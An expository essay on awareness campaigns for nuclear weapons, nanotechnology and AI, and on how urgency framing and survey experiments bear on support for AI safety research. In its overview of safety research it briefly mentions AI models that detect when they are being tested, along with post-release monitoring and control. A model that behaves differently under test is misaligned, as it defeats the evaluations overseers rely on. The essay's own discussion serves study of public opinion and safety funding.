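# Public awareness campaigns for emerging technologies, and how urgency framing affects support for AI safety research

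## What awareness campaigns try to change, and how their effects are measured

A public awareness campaign for an emerging technology is an organised attempt to change what people know, think or do about it while its effects are still uncertain. Atomic scientists ran one about nuclear weapons from 1945, and other groups have since run them about nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI campaigners believe the technology carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many also believe that little time remains to deal with this risk, and they tell the public so to win support for preventive work. Researchers can measure how well that message works without knowing whether the campaigners are right about the danger.

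### The research and the people who pay for it

AI safety research is technical and scientific work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm would be, and includes the difficult task of testing a model that can detect when it is being tested. Development covers safety methods that engineers apply before release, control covers monitoring and intervention afterwards, and societal resilience covers preparation for failures that the other measures do not prevent. The paper excludes research on AI policy. This distinction matters when reading polls, because someone can want strict laws on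 AI without having a view on research funding.

Companies, governments and private donors pay for this work, and all three contribute to the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the science philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the organisers thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private donor; most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other wealthy donors, has directed $266 million towards reducing AI risk since 2018. These donors also fund training,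 events and policy work, so the totals overstate how much researchers receive.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners who want safeguards have to make voters care more about AI, because elected politicians respond to public demand mostly on issues that voters rank high. On its account, institutions and lobbies largely settle the other issues, and the technology industry has a strong lobby. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they are making a case for their own line of work.

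The argument also fits regulation better than research. Regulation imposes costs on companies, which have a reason to fight it, whereas a research grant has few opponents and a ministry can approve one without voters noticing. Even for regulation, campaigners can appeal directly to politicians. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the advocacy group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

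Not all campaigners want research money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, used to concentrate on technical work. In a strategy update, MIRI said it expected that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course. MIRI (2024) then set out a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. That campaign might succeed completely without increasing research funding. "Support for AI safety" can mean support for research, for regulation or for a halt, and if a survey does not specify which, readers cannot tell what respondents supported.

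### From hearing a message to paying for something

There are several steps between hearing a warning and acting on it, and each has its own kind of evidence. The questions in the table are examples.

| Step | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the risk | "How much have you heard about dangers from advanced AI?" |
| Risk perception | How likely or how serious a person judges the danger to be | "How worried are you that people will lose control of AI?" |
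| Salience | How high people rank the issue among the problems facing their country | An open question about the country's main problem |
| Policy support | Backing a particular measure | "Should the government spend more on AI safety research?" |
| Mobilisation | Turning opinion into acts such as signing, donating, writing to a representative or protesting | Signatures, letters, attendance |
| Money | Donations received or public funds committed | Accounts and budgets |

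Risk perception and salience are easy to confuse, but they differ mostly in who brings up the subject. A pollster who measures risk perception by asking "how worried are you about AI?" has already put AI in the respondent's mind. To measure salience, Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without listing options, so anyone who answers "AI" thought of it unprompted.

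Measures of risk perception and salience can give very different results. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A respondent can consistently say that runaway AI worries her and that unemployment matters more, because her perception of the risk can rise without AI becoming more salient to her.

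The pattern was similar in autumn 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, while *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that American voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

People do not have to go through the steps in order. A wealthy donor can give millions to a cause that no voter has heard of, and a citizen can support a research budget when asked and never think of it again. Worry may also fail to lead to action if people lack efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that they can help bring it about. Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. It is probably weakest when policy support is used to predict donations, because respondents can express support without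 giving anything up.

### What an urgent message consists of

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction. Urgency framing presents a risk as severe, near in time and in need of action now. Campaigners usually deliver the three parts together, but each can stand alone:

- "Advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth" is about severity.
- "AI that powerful may exist within three years" is about nearness.
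- "Write to your representative this week and ask for more money for AI safety research" is the call to act now.

The sentence about nearness contains a timeline, which is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. AI timelines often concern transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline need not be frightening, since an investor might be delighted to hear that transformative AI is three years away.

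A researcher who tests all three sentences as one message can learn whether it works, but not which sentences caused the effect. Separating their effects requires testing every combination of included and omitted sentences, which takes eight versions and many respondents. Most tests are simpler, so it helps to read the exact words participants saw before attributing an effect to urgency.

### How a survey experiment works

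In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in age, politics, prior worry and even traits nobody measured, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the messages. One group, the control group, usually gets no message. Druckman, Freese and colleagues say the method is attractive because it combines an experiment's power to identify causes with a sample that represents the population. They add that such samples are expensive, and that many researchers use students or online volunteers instead.

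In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported a fairly typical experiment on 1,936 American adults, run in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group read nothing more, a second also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a third read instead that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and a fourth read both messages. The negative message described a severe threat but gave no date and did not call for action. The researchers also varied the pictures, from none to the killer robot of the *Terminator* films. Participants rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers into an index from 0 to 4.

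An ordinary poll measures opinion at one moment but cannot show what caused it. In a focus group, a moderator talks at length with about eight people to learn how they describe an issue and what they misunderstand, but the group is too small to estimate what share of a country agrees. A before-and-after survey has the advantage of studying a real campaign, but other events can affect the results. If worry about AI rises by six points during a month of advertising, and a serious AI accident makes the news in the same month, researchers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the advertising without a comparable group that did not see it.

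### Reading the result

Take an invented experiment with 600 people in each of two groups. In the control group 50% support more public money for AI safety research, and among those who read an urgent message 55% do. The difference is 5 percentage points. Another draw of 1,200 people would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how much such figures vary by chance:

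√(0.50 × 0.50 / 600 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 600) ≈ 0.029, or about 2.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −0.6 to 10.6 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true effect.

This interval includes zero, so by the usual convention the researchers report "no significant effect". The data fit an effect of 10 points, which would be a large gain for a campaign, about as well as they fit zero, and the experiment was too small to tell the two apart. Many readers wrongly conclude from such a result that the message did nothing. If the true effect were exactly 5 points, a study of this size would reach significance only about four times in ten, and the researchers would need some 1,560 people per group to raise that to eight in ten. A second invented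 study, with 6,000 people per group and a difference of half a point, has an interval from about −1.3 to 2.3. That result is not significant either, but it does rule out a large effect.

In the Bingaman experiment, average support for AI on a five-point scale was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 after the optimistic message and 2.41 after the warning. Neither message differed significantly from the control, but the two differed significantly from each other because their averages fell on opposite sides of the control, making the gap between them twice as large as the gap between either one and the control. The published figures imply a rough 95% interval of −0.21 to +0.03 for the warning's effect compared with no message. The warning may have lowered support slightly or had no effect, and a large effect is unlikely.

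What the index measures matters as much as the interval. One of its three questions is about public funding for AI research in general. Someone alarmed by the warning might want less funding for that and more for AI safety research, but the index would show only a fall in support. This makes it a poor guide to the support that safety researchers want.

### The usual weaknesses

Most survey experiments show people a message once and collect their answers minutes later. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their study. A single sentence is much weaker than months of news coverage, so their experiment may understate what a campaign could do, but answers given straight after reading may overstate the lasting effect.

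Alexander Coppock's model in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* helps explain why effects can fade. In this model, people weight their considerations about a subject and answer a survey question with the weighted average. Someone might score AI at +2 for its help to medicine and −2 for the chance that it escapes control. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, her answer is +0.4. If a warning makes her dwell on the risk and the weights swap, she answers −0.4, although she has learned nothing new. If the weights drift back over the following days, her answer will too. Only a second interview can show whether this happened, and few researchers pay for one.

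Stated intentions are also weak evidence, because ticking "I would sign a petition" takes a second and commits participants to nothing. Real signatures are better evidence, as are donations that participants choose to make from their study fee.

Many people have already heard warnings about AI, and the control group may also include some of them. In that case, the experiment measures the effect of one more warning, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of the first.

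Most participants in a survey experiment read only one side's message and are paid to finish. Outside the survey, people can scroll past a message, and opponents answer it. Bingaman's fourth group read both messages. Its average of 2.55 was between those of the two one-sided groups and not significantly different from either.

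## Nuclear weapons: the atomic scientists' warnings and The Day After

Atomic scientists were the first experts to warn the public that a technology they had helped to build could destroy civilisation. Their campaign of 1945 to 1947 had definite demands, so historians can compare those demands with the results. Almost forty years later, the television film *The Day After* allowed researchers to interview the same people before and after a frightening message about nuclear war.

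### The scientists' movement

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, expected an arms race before the public knew the bomb existed. Seven of them, including the physicist Leo Szilard, warned of one in the Franck Report of 1945. After Hiroshima, the scientists' new associations kept quiet for two months at the War Department's request. In October they publicly opposed the May-Johnson bill, which they thought would put nuclear science under total military control. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), by the end of that month people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

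Prominent figures in the atomic scientists' movement included the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, and the physicist Edward Condon. From 1946, Albert Einstein chaired a committee that raised money for it. Most of the movement's members were young working scientists. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, did not join.

The scientists lectured, broadcast and wrote for magazines, and their message had all three parts of urgency framing. In a 1946 appeal for public support, Einstein wrote that "mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment". The scientists also published an essay collection, *One World or None*. According to the magazine Inkstick, Nobel laureates wrote about half of it, and it proposed a world government in control of nuclear energy.

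The movement did well on domestic policy. The May-Johnson bill was effectively dead by December 1945. In August 1946 the McMahon Act put atomic energy under a civilian commission, although Congress had amended the bill to reflect growing fears about spies. The scientists most wanted international control, but that effort failed. The United States took a plan to the United Nations, where talks deadlocked after a few years. Drueding argues that this was because American public support could not change the minds of foreign leaders. The domestic campaign was easier because it had a bill to defeat, a Congress that answered to voters, and an ally, Senator Brian McMahon, who chaired the relevant committee. It is hard to say how much fear contributed to the domestic victory.

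The movement was largely finished by 1950. Drueding puts much of the blame on accusations of communism, which caused scientists to lose their security clearances and led the groups to police their own members. According to a history from Pace University, ordinary people had also become more interested in nuclear energy and in the idea of the bomb as a deterrent.

### Whether fear helped the arms race

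David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the new civilian commission, thought the scare campaign was a mistake. In 1947 he complained that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would get the country nowhere (quoted in Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*).

In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argued that the scientists' campaign had prepared support for the arms build-up it was meant to prevent. The scientists had frightened Americans to make international control look like the only escape. When the talks failed, Americans were still frightened, and a bigger American arsenal was the protection on offer. Some critics now make a similar argument about AI, saying that talk of its imminent arrival encourages a race to build it.

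Some survey evidence fits this. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and reported that in the early 1950s, 68% of respondents expected the military to prevent heavy damage in an atomic attack or to protect them completely. People who believed that had a reason to respond to fear by wanting a stronger military. But these respondents were surveyed after the first Soviet test, and the figure does not show whether the scientists' lectures influenced anyone's opinion.

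Other accounts suggest the campaign mattered less. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* quotes Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear, who writes that in the first few years people "did not fear anything specific or immediate". If so, the scientists had produced a general unease, and there was less dread to turn into support for the build-up. The race also had causes outside American opinion. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority after Hiroshima, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. These events would probably have led Congress to pay for more weapons anyway. Boyer's argument better explains why the public accepted the build-up than why it happened.

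Boyer also describes a case where fear helped restrain the arms race. In *Fallout* (1998), he writes that public alarm about radioactive fallout played a crucial role in bringing about the test ban treaty of 1963. From 1954, scientists and journalists told people that bomb tests were spreading strontium 90, which causes cancer and was accumulating in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Activist groups used this alarm to press for a ban. The harm was already happening, and governments could stop most of it by testing underground without giving up any weapons, which was far less than international control had required of them.

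### The Doomsday Clock

The movement's most durable device is a drawing of a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, printed it on its cover in June 1947 with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editors have moved the hands many times since. Overpeck records settings of four minutes in 1981 and three in December 1983. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1982) named a BBC lecture, *Four Minutes to Midnight*, after the 1981 setting and printed the clock symbol in the published version.

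The Clock conveys severity and nearness in one image, but it does not indicate what anyone should do. Its minutes do not correspond to any length of time, so events cannot refute a setting as they can a forecast that gives a date. The editors can move the hands back to report progress, but they have never put them further than 17 minutes from midnight. A commentator in Dissident Voice complains that the Clock guarantees "a permanent state of terrifying insecurity". Its effect on opinion is hard to measure, because the editors usually move the hands in response to events that frighten people anyway.

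### The Day After

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million and reports that 46% of homes with a television, and 62% of those using one at the time, had it on. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a figure of over 80 million. By either figure, at least a third of the country saw it.

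The Day After follows a doctor, a farming family and some airmen in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Most of the survivors it follows are dead or dying by the end. No character takes a position on arms policy, and in a closing caption the film-makers say only that they hope nations will find the means to avert such a day. The film conveys how severe a nuclear attack would be but includes hardly any call to act.

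The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its groups obtained advance copies of *The Day After*, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast. Conservatives expected panic, and the White House communications director predicted hopelessness, but the hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet.

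Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked people how much they thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it, whether they expected or wanted to survive one, whether their own political acts could help to prevent it, and whether they intended to do anything. Viewers had chosen to watch, so they may already have differed from non-viewers. Crossen and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast on the same evening. This left little time for other news to affect the answers, but the surveys could capture only first reactions. They also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups.

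### Worry, policy views and action

The clearest effect was that people thought more about nuclear war. In a review of dozens of studies of the film, Fiske concludes that this increased interest faded within several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some felt more worried for at least a couple of weeks, though not every researcher found an emotional effect.

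The film could easily get credit for public worry that was already there. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) collects polls for *Time* magazine on how much Americans worried about nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film. Eight of the nine points gained between June and December came before the broadcast. Nuclear war also stayed well behind the economy as a national concern. In a December survey, 18% named it as the top problem, and 52% named an economic one.

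Policy views hardly moved. Fiske cites fourteen papers, which used national, local and classroom samples and followed up minutes to months later, and none found an effect on nuclear policy preferences. Support for a mutual freeze may not have risen because 77% of Americans already favoured one, but researchers also found essentially no change in views on defence spending or trust in the government's handling of war and peace, where opinion was less one-sided. In 1987 William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, polled viewers of *Amerika*, an ABC series about a Soviet takeover of the United States, whose political appeal was the opposite of that of *The Day After*. Their views also changed little. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that the share who thought military spending was too high went from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it too low stayed at 15%.

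Crossen and colleagues did find one shift, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan. In a reply the administration had prepared, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC immediately after the film that preventing nuclear war had been American policy for decades. Viewers who never wanted such a war to happen could take the film as an argument for deterrence.

The evidence on action is more mixed. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to intend some antinuclear activity after the film. The same respondents felt less able to make a difference, although Fiske's wider review found essentially no effect on this feeling. Accounts of what people did differ slightly. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count the calls, while Fiske says there was no flood of calls or letters. ABC received about 1,000 calls, a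 tiny number for such a large audience. People did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Schofield and Pavelchak survey as evidence that the film mobilised the public, but this overstates the finding, because the survey measured intentions rather than actions.

Fiske's findings about activists help explain the gap between dread and action. Activists' attitudes to nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than other people's. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could prevent it. Similarly, Powell describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman in which high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war were more inclined to take part in politics, while those who thought annihilation likely were less inclined. These are correlations, so confident people may just be more likely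 to become activists. Still, they lend some support to *Scared stiff* (1986), an essay in the Bulletin that accused activists of numbing people with descriptions of destruction and recommended anger, love, hope and action instead.

### What the film added to the freeze movement

The freeze movement was already large when ABC showed the film. Several churches had endorsed a freeze in 1981, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982. In Powell's polls, belief that nuclear war was likely also peaked in 1982. The film came too late to have caused any of this, and the movement's publicity helped make the broadcast a national event.

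Even the changes in late 1983 are difficult to credit to the film alone. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of them across their whole sample, including people who had not watched, and concluded that the controversy around the film had contributed. Another possible influence was the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun. The astronomer Carl Sagan had announced it three weeks before the film aired, in a widely read Sunday magazine and with help from a public relations firm. The film and the controversy probably led to some weeks of attention, bleaker expectations about surviving a war and a wave of enquiries to antinuclear groups.

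The film may have had more influence on Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell believes that it began a change of mind that led to Reagan's later negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev over missiles in Europe. Overpeck found no immediate change in foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the deployment of new missiles in Europe and, by his later account, ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles. That order is the closest this episode comes to an example of fear producing support for research, and the support went to a programme that, according to Boyer, had already undercut the freeze campaign.

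### Memory of Hiroshima and the war

AI campaigners sometimes cite the antinuclear movements as a precedent. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, credits them with the 1963 test ban and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that *The Day After* can serve as a model. In their view, it succeeded because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the destruction of the Second World War. They think people engage more easily with a danger they can relate to their own experience, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

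The audience studies give this argument less support than one might expect. If memory of the war had made the film effective, older viewers should have reacted most strongly. Instead, young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot, although older viewers may have had less to learn. Hiroshima also didn't give most Americans a concrete picture of nuclear war. Fiske found that they described it mostly in abstract terms and focused on ruined buildings, whereas survivors of the bombing spoke almost entirely of human suffering. A 1970 study of an earlier film about the real bombings, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, found that viewers, as in 1983, became more anxious and had less desire to survive a nuclear war but did not change their policy views.

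Memory of the bombings probably mattered at an earlier stage, because after August 1945 the scientists did not have to persuade the public that an atomic bomb could destroy a city and could go straight to the question of who should control it. People who warn of an unprecedented danger must first show that it is real. But a message like *The Day After* might change more views where people have not yet made up their minds. The film changed few in 1983, partly because most Americans already had settled views on nuclear weapons.

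## Nanotechnology: early warnings, divided opinion and safety research budgets

In the early 2000s few Americans had thought about nanotechnology, let alone formed views as settled as those on nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where familiar materials can take on new properties. Before most people had heard of it, writers had warned that it might destroy life on Earth. Researchers could therefore test how people respond when they first learn about a new risk. Government accounts also show how much was spent studying that risk.

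### From grey goo to fine particles

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler was enthusiastic about them, but he also calculated how fast they could multiply if unchecked. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In under two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, provided they did not run out of raw material. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

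The idea reached a wider audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine for giving up research on the most dangerous self-replicating technologies. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a swarm of tiny machines that killed people. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the danger.

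Some scientists answered that the machines were impossible. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms, and in 2003 he said Drexler's circle had "scared our children". Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In 2004 they reported finding no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future, and they recommended research on manufactured particles that people might inhale. Drexler co-wrote a paper that year arguing that nanoscale manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators.

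According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011), the campaigners ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In 2003 the group asked governments to consider extending the moratorium to products that bring synthetic nanoparticles into contact with the skin, lungs or gut. Phillip Bond, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, replied that a halt or even a slowdown "would be the most unethical of choices".

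Laboratories could run experiments on particles but not on grey goo. Researchers who put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice found lung damage, though other scientists suggested that contaminants in such samples might be to blame. Grey goo had given the subject publicity, but the safety research that governments later funded was on materials already in use.

### What people made of balanced information

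In polls from the early 2000s, the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more than everyone else did. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009).

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a 2008 working paper by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reports an online survey of 1,862 American adults in December 2006. Of those asked, 53% had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard "just a little". About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and another on risks. The benefits included stronger materials, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risks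 were that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. Participants then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher scores being more favourable.

The two paragraphs of information made almost no difference to the average, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. But the researchers had also measured people's values, and the information moved two groups in opposite directions. "Hierarchical individualists", who favour clear lines of authority and want individuals to look after themselves, averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility, averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The information therefore widened the gap between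 the two groups from 0.08 to 0.24 points.

The working paper also suggests why the polls had misled people. Of participants who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The knowledgeable participants were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Kahan said in a summary by the Pew Charitable Trusts, *Nanotechnology* (2008), that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies first.

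### How values might shape the response

Kahan calls the process behind these results cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit one's values. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues describe how it might work. A person has a gut feeling about a new technology before she knows much about it. Her values influence that feeling. They determine whether she sees the technology as human mastery or hubris, and whether she would dislike or welcome the restrictions on business that she expects to follow if a danger is admitted. She then gives more credit to information that fits the feeling, especially from people who share her outlook. She also has a reason to keep the belief, because disagreeing with those people could lose her their support. As more people go through this, each group hears mostly one opinion and the groups'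 views move further apart.

A second experiment tested the claim about trust. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, a summary of the research programme, that participants tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Participants with different outlooks tended to converge when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate. This suggests that campaigners can reduce polarisation by recruiting messengers with varied values, although the fictional experts had no reputation or record to attack.

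There are several reasons for caution about the main experiment:

- The shifts were small, at 0.16 points for each of the two types. Only about 350 people read the information, and they were divided among four types. The researchers compared many groups and used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly.
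- Different responses to the same text need not come from protecting an identity. Someone who thinks companies often hide hazards has a reason to take "no conclusive research" as bad news, and someone who trusts companies has a reason not to. The experiment cannot distinguish this from bias.
- Many of the opinions may have been guesses. About nine in ten participants gave a view on a technology that most of them barely knew, and a view formed in seconds might not last the week.

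The mechanism is also easy to read into events after the fact. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate nanotechnology, after its officials had asked a planned university laboratory, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" The rule only required laboratories and manufacturers to report how they would handle the particles. Kahan and his colleagues treat this as an example of gut feeling at work, but requiring reports was also a sensible way for the city to learn about the particles.

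Kahan and Rejeski feared that nanotechnology would become the subject of lasting political conflict, as nuclear power and genetically modified food had, though they thought this was avoidable. Conflict on anything like that scale has not happened, possibly because politicians and campaigners never gave most people a reason to take sides.

### Four news stories about the same technology

Kahan's group also ran a framing experiment on 1,600 Americans. Everyone read a fictitious news story with the same box of balanced information, but each version emphasised one of four uses of nanotechnology in its headline, opening and ending. The researchers then scored how large people thought the risks were relative to the benefits on a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning more risk.

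| Use emphasised | Everyone | White male hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.03 |
| Government monitoring of pollution | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.01 |
| Businesses that clean up the environment | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.14 |
| Defence against chemical and biological weapons | 3.26 | 2.99 | 3.36 |

The white male hierarchical individualists reacted much as predicted. In the consumer goods version, 49% agreed that nanotechnology's risks were likely to be large, compared with 62% in the pollution monitoring version. Egalitarian communitarians answered almost identically in both. The researchers had hoped that the clean-up story, which combined business with environmental protection, would reassure both groups, but a gap remained.

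The defence story also surprised Kahan and Rejeski. It presented nanotechnology as protection against a terrible danger, yet its readers saw the most risk in nanotechnology itself. Kahan and Rejeski suspect that fear of the weapons spread to the technology. Because every participant read one of the stories, the result could also mean that the consumer story was reassuring and the defence story had little effect. If fear does spread this way, it could cause trouble for a campaign that frightens people about AI and then asks them to fund more AI research, even safety research.

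All four stories were about uses for society at large. Bingaman and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Cobb suggesting that nanotechnology frames may have stronger effects when they name risks or benefits to individuals.

Campaigners who checked only the national average in these experiments would have wrongly concluded that the two paragraphs had no effect. The results give little support to the hope that informing the public produces agreement. But participants judged only whether nanotechnology was more beneficial than risky. They were not asked whether the government should study the risks, and people who disagree about how large the risks are can still want them studied.

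### What the government spent on safety

The United States has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001. Each agency sets its own budget, and the initiative adds them up. The table combines figures from the 2011 report with later ones from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

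| Fiscal year | Environmental, health and safety research ($ million) | All nanotechnology research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,913 | 4.7% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,488 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248 | 2.4% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449 | 1.1% |

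The figures for 2024 and 2026 cover a category called "responsible development", so the comparison with earlier years is rough. The peak share in 2013 is also due in large part to a cut of about $256 million in the Defense Department's nanotechnology spending, which reduced the total. The earlier growth was real, however. If safety research had kept its 2006 share, it would have received only about $53 million in 2010.

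Even the older figures are uncertain. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 236 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2010. For 43 of them, worth about $15 million, it was not clear that safety was the main purpose. But a special count by the White House budget office found $67 million of safety research in 2006, compared with the official $37.7 million.

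### Who pressed for the money

Public concern probably did not drive the increase directly, since most people knew almost nothing about nanotechnology when the increase began. The pressure came mainly from people who followed the subject professionally. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended more safety research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group that also helped pay for Kahan's studies, wanted 10% of the budget to go to safety. So did the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry association. The Environmental Defense Fund asked for at least $100 million a year.

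Industry had its own reasons to agree with the campaigners. In a 2006 survey of nanotechnology business leaders, 97% thought it important for the government to address possible health and environmental risks. The National Research Council later reported that some industries had avoided nanotechnology for fear that consumers would reject it. Bond, who opposed any slowdown, said that addressing ethical and social concerns was essential to rapid adoption. Public opinion may therefore have had some influence because companies and officials anticipated how it might change.

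The law played a limited part in safety spending. Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2003, by 405 votes to 19 in the House of Representatives. The Act did not reserve a share of funding for safety, but it required regular outside reviews, which gave experts a formal occasion to ask for more safety funding, and spending reports by category, which made the safety budget easier to see. In 2008, Bart Gordon, the chairman of the House science committee, threatened to make a 10% share for safety compulsory, according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008). Members introduced bills to renew the Act over the following years, but Congress enacted none of them, and the safety share never reached 10%. Gordon's threat may still have encouraged agencies to spend more on safety.

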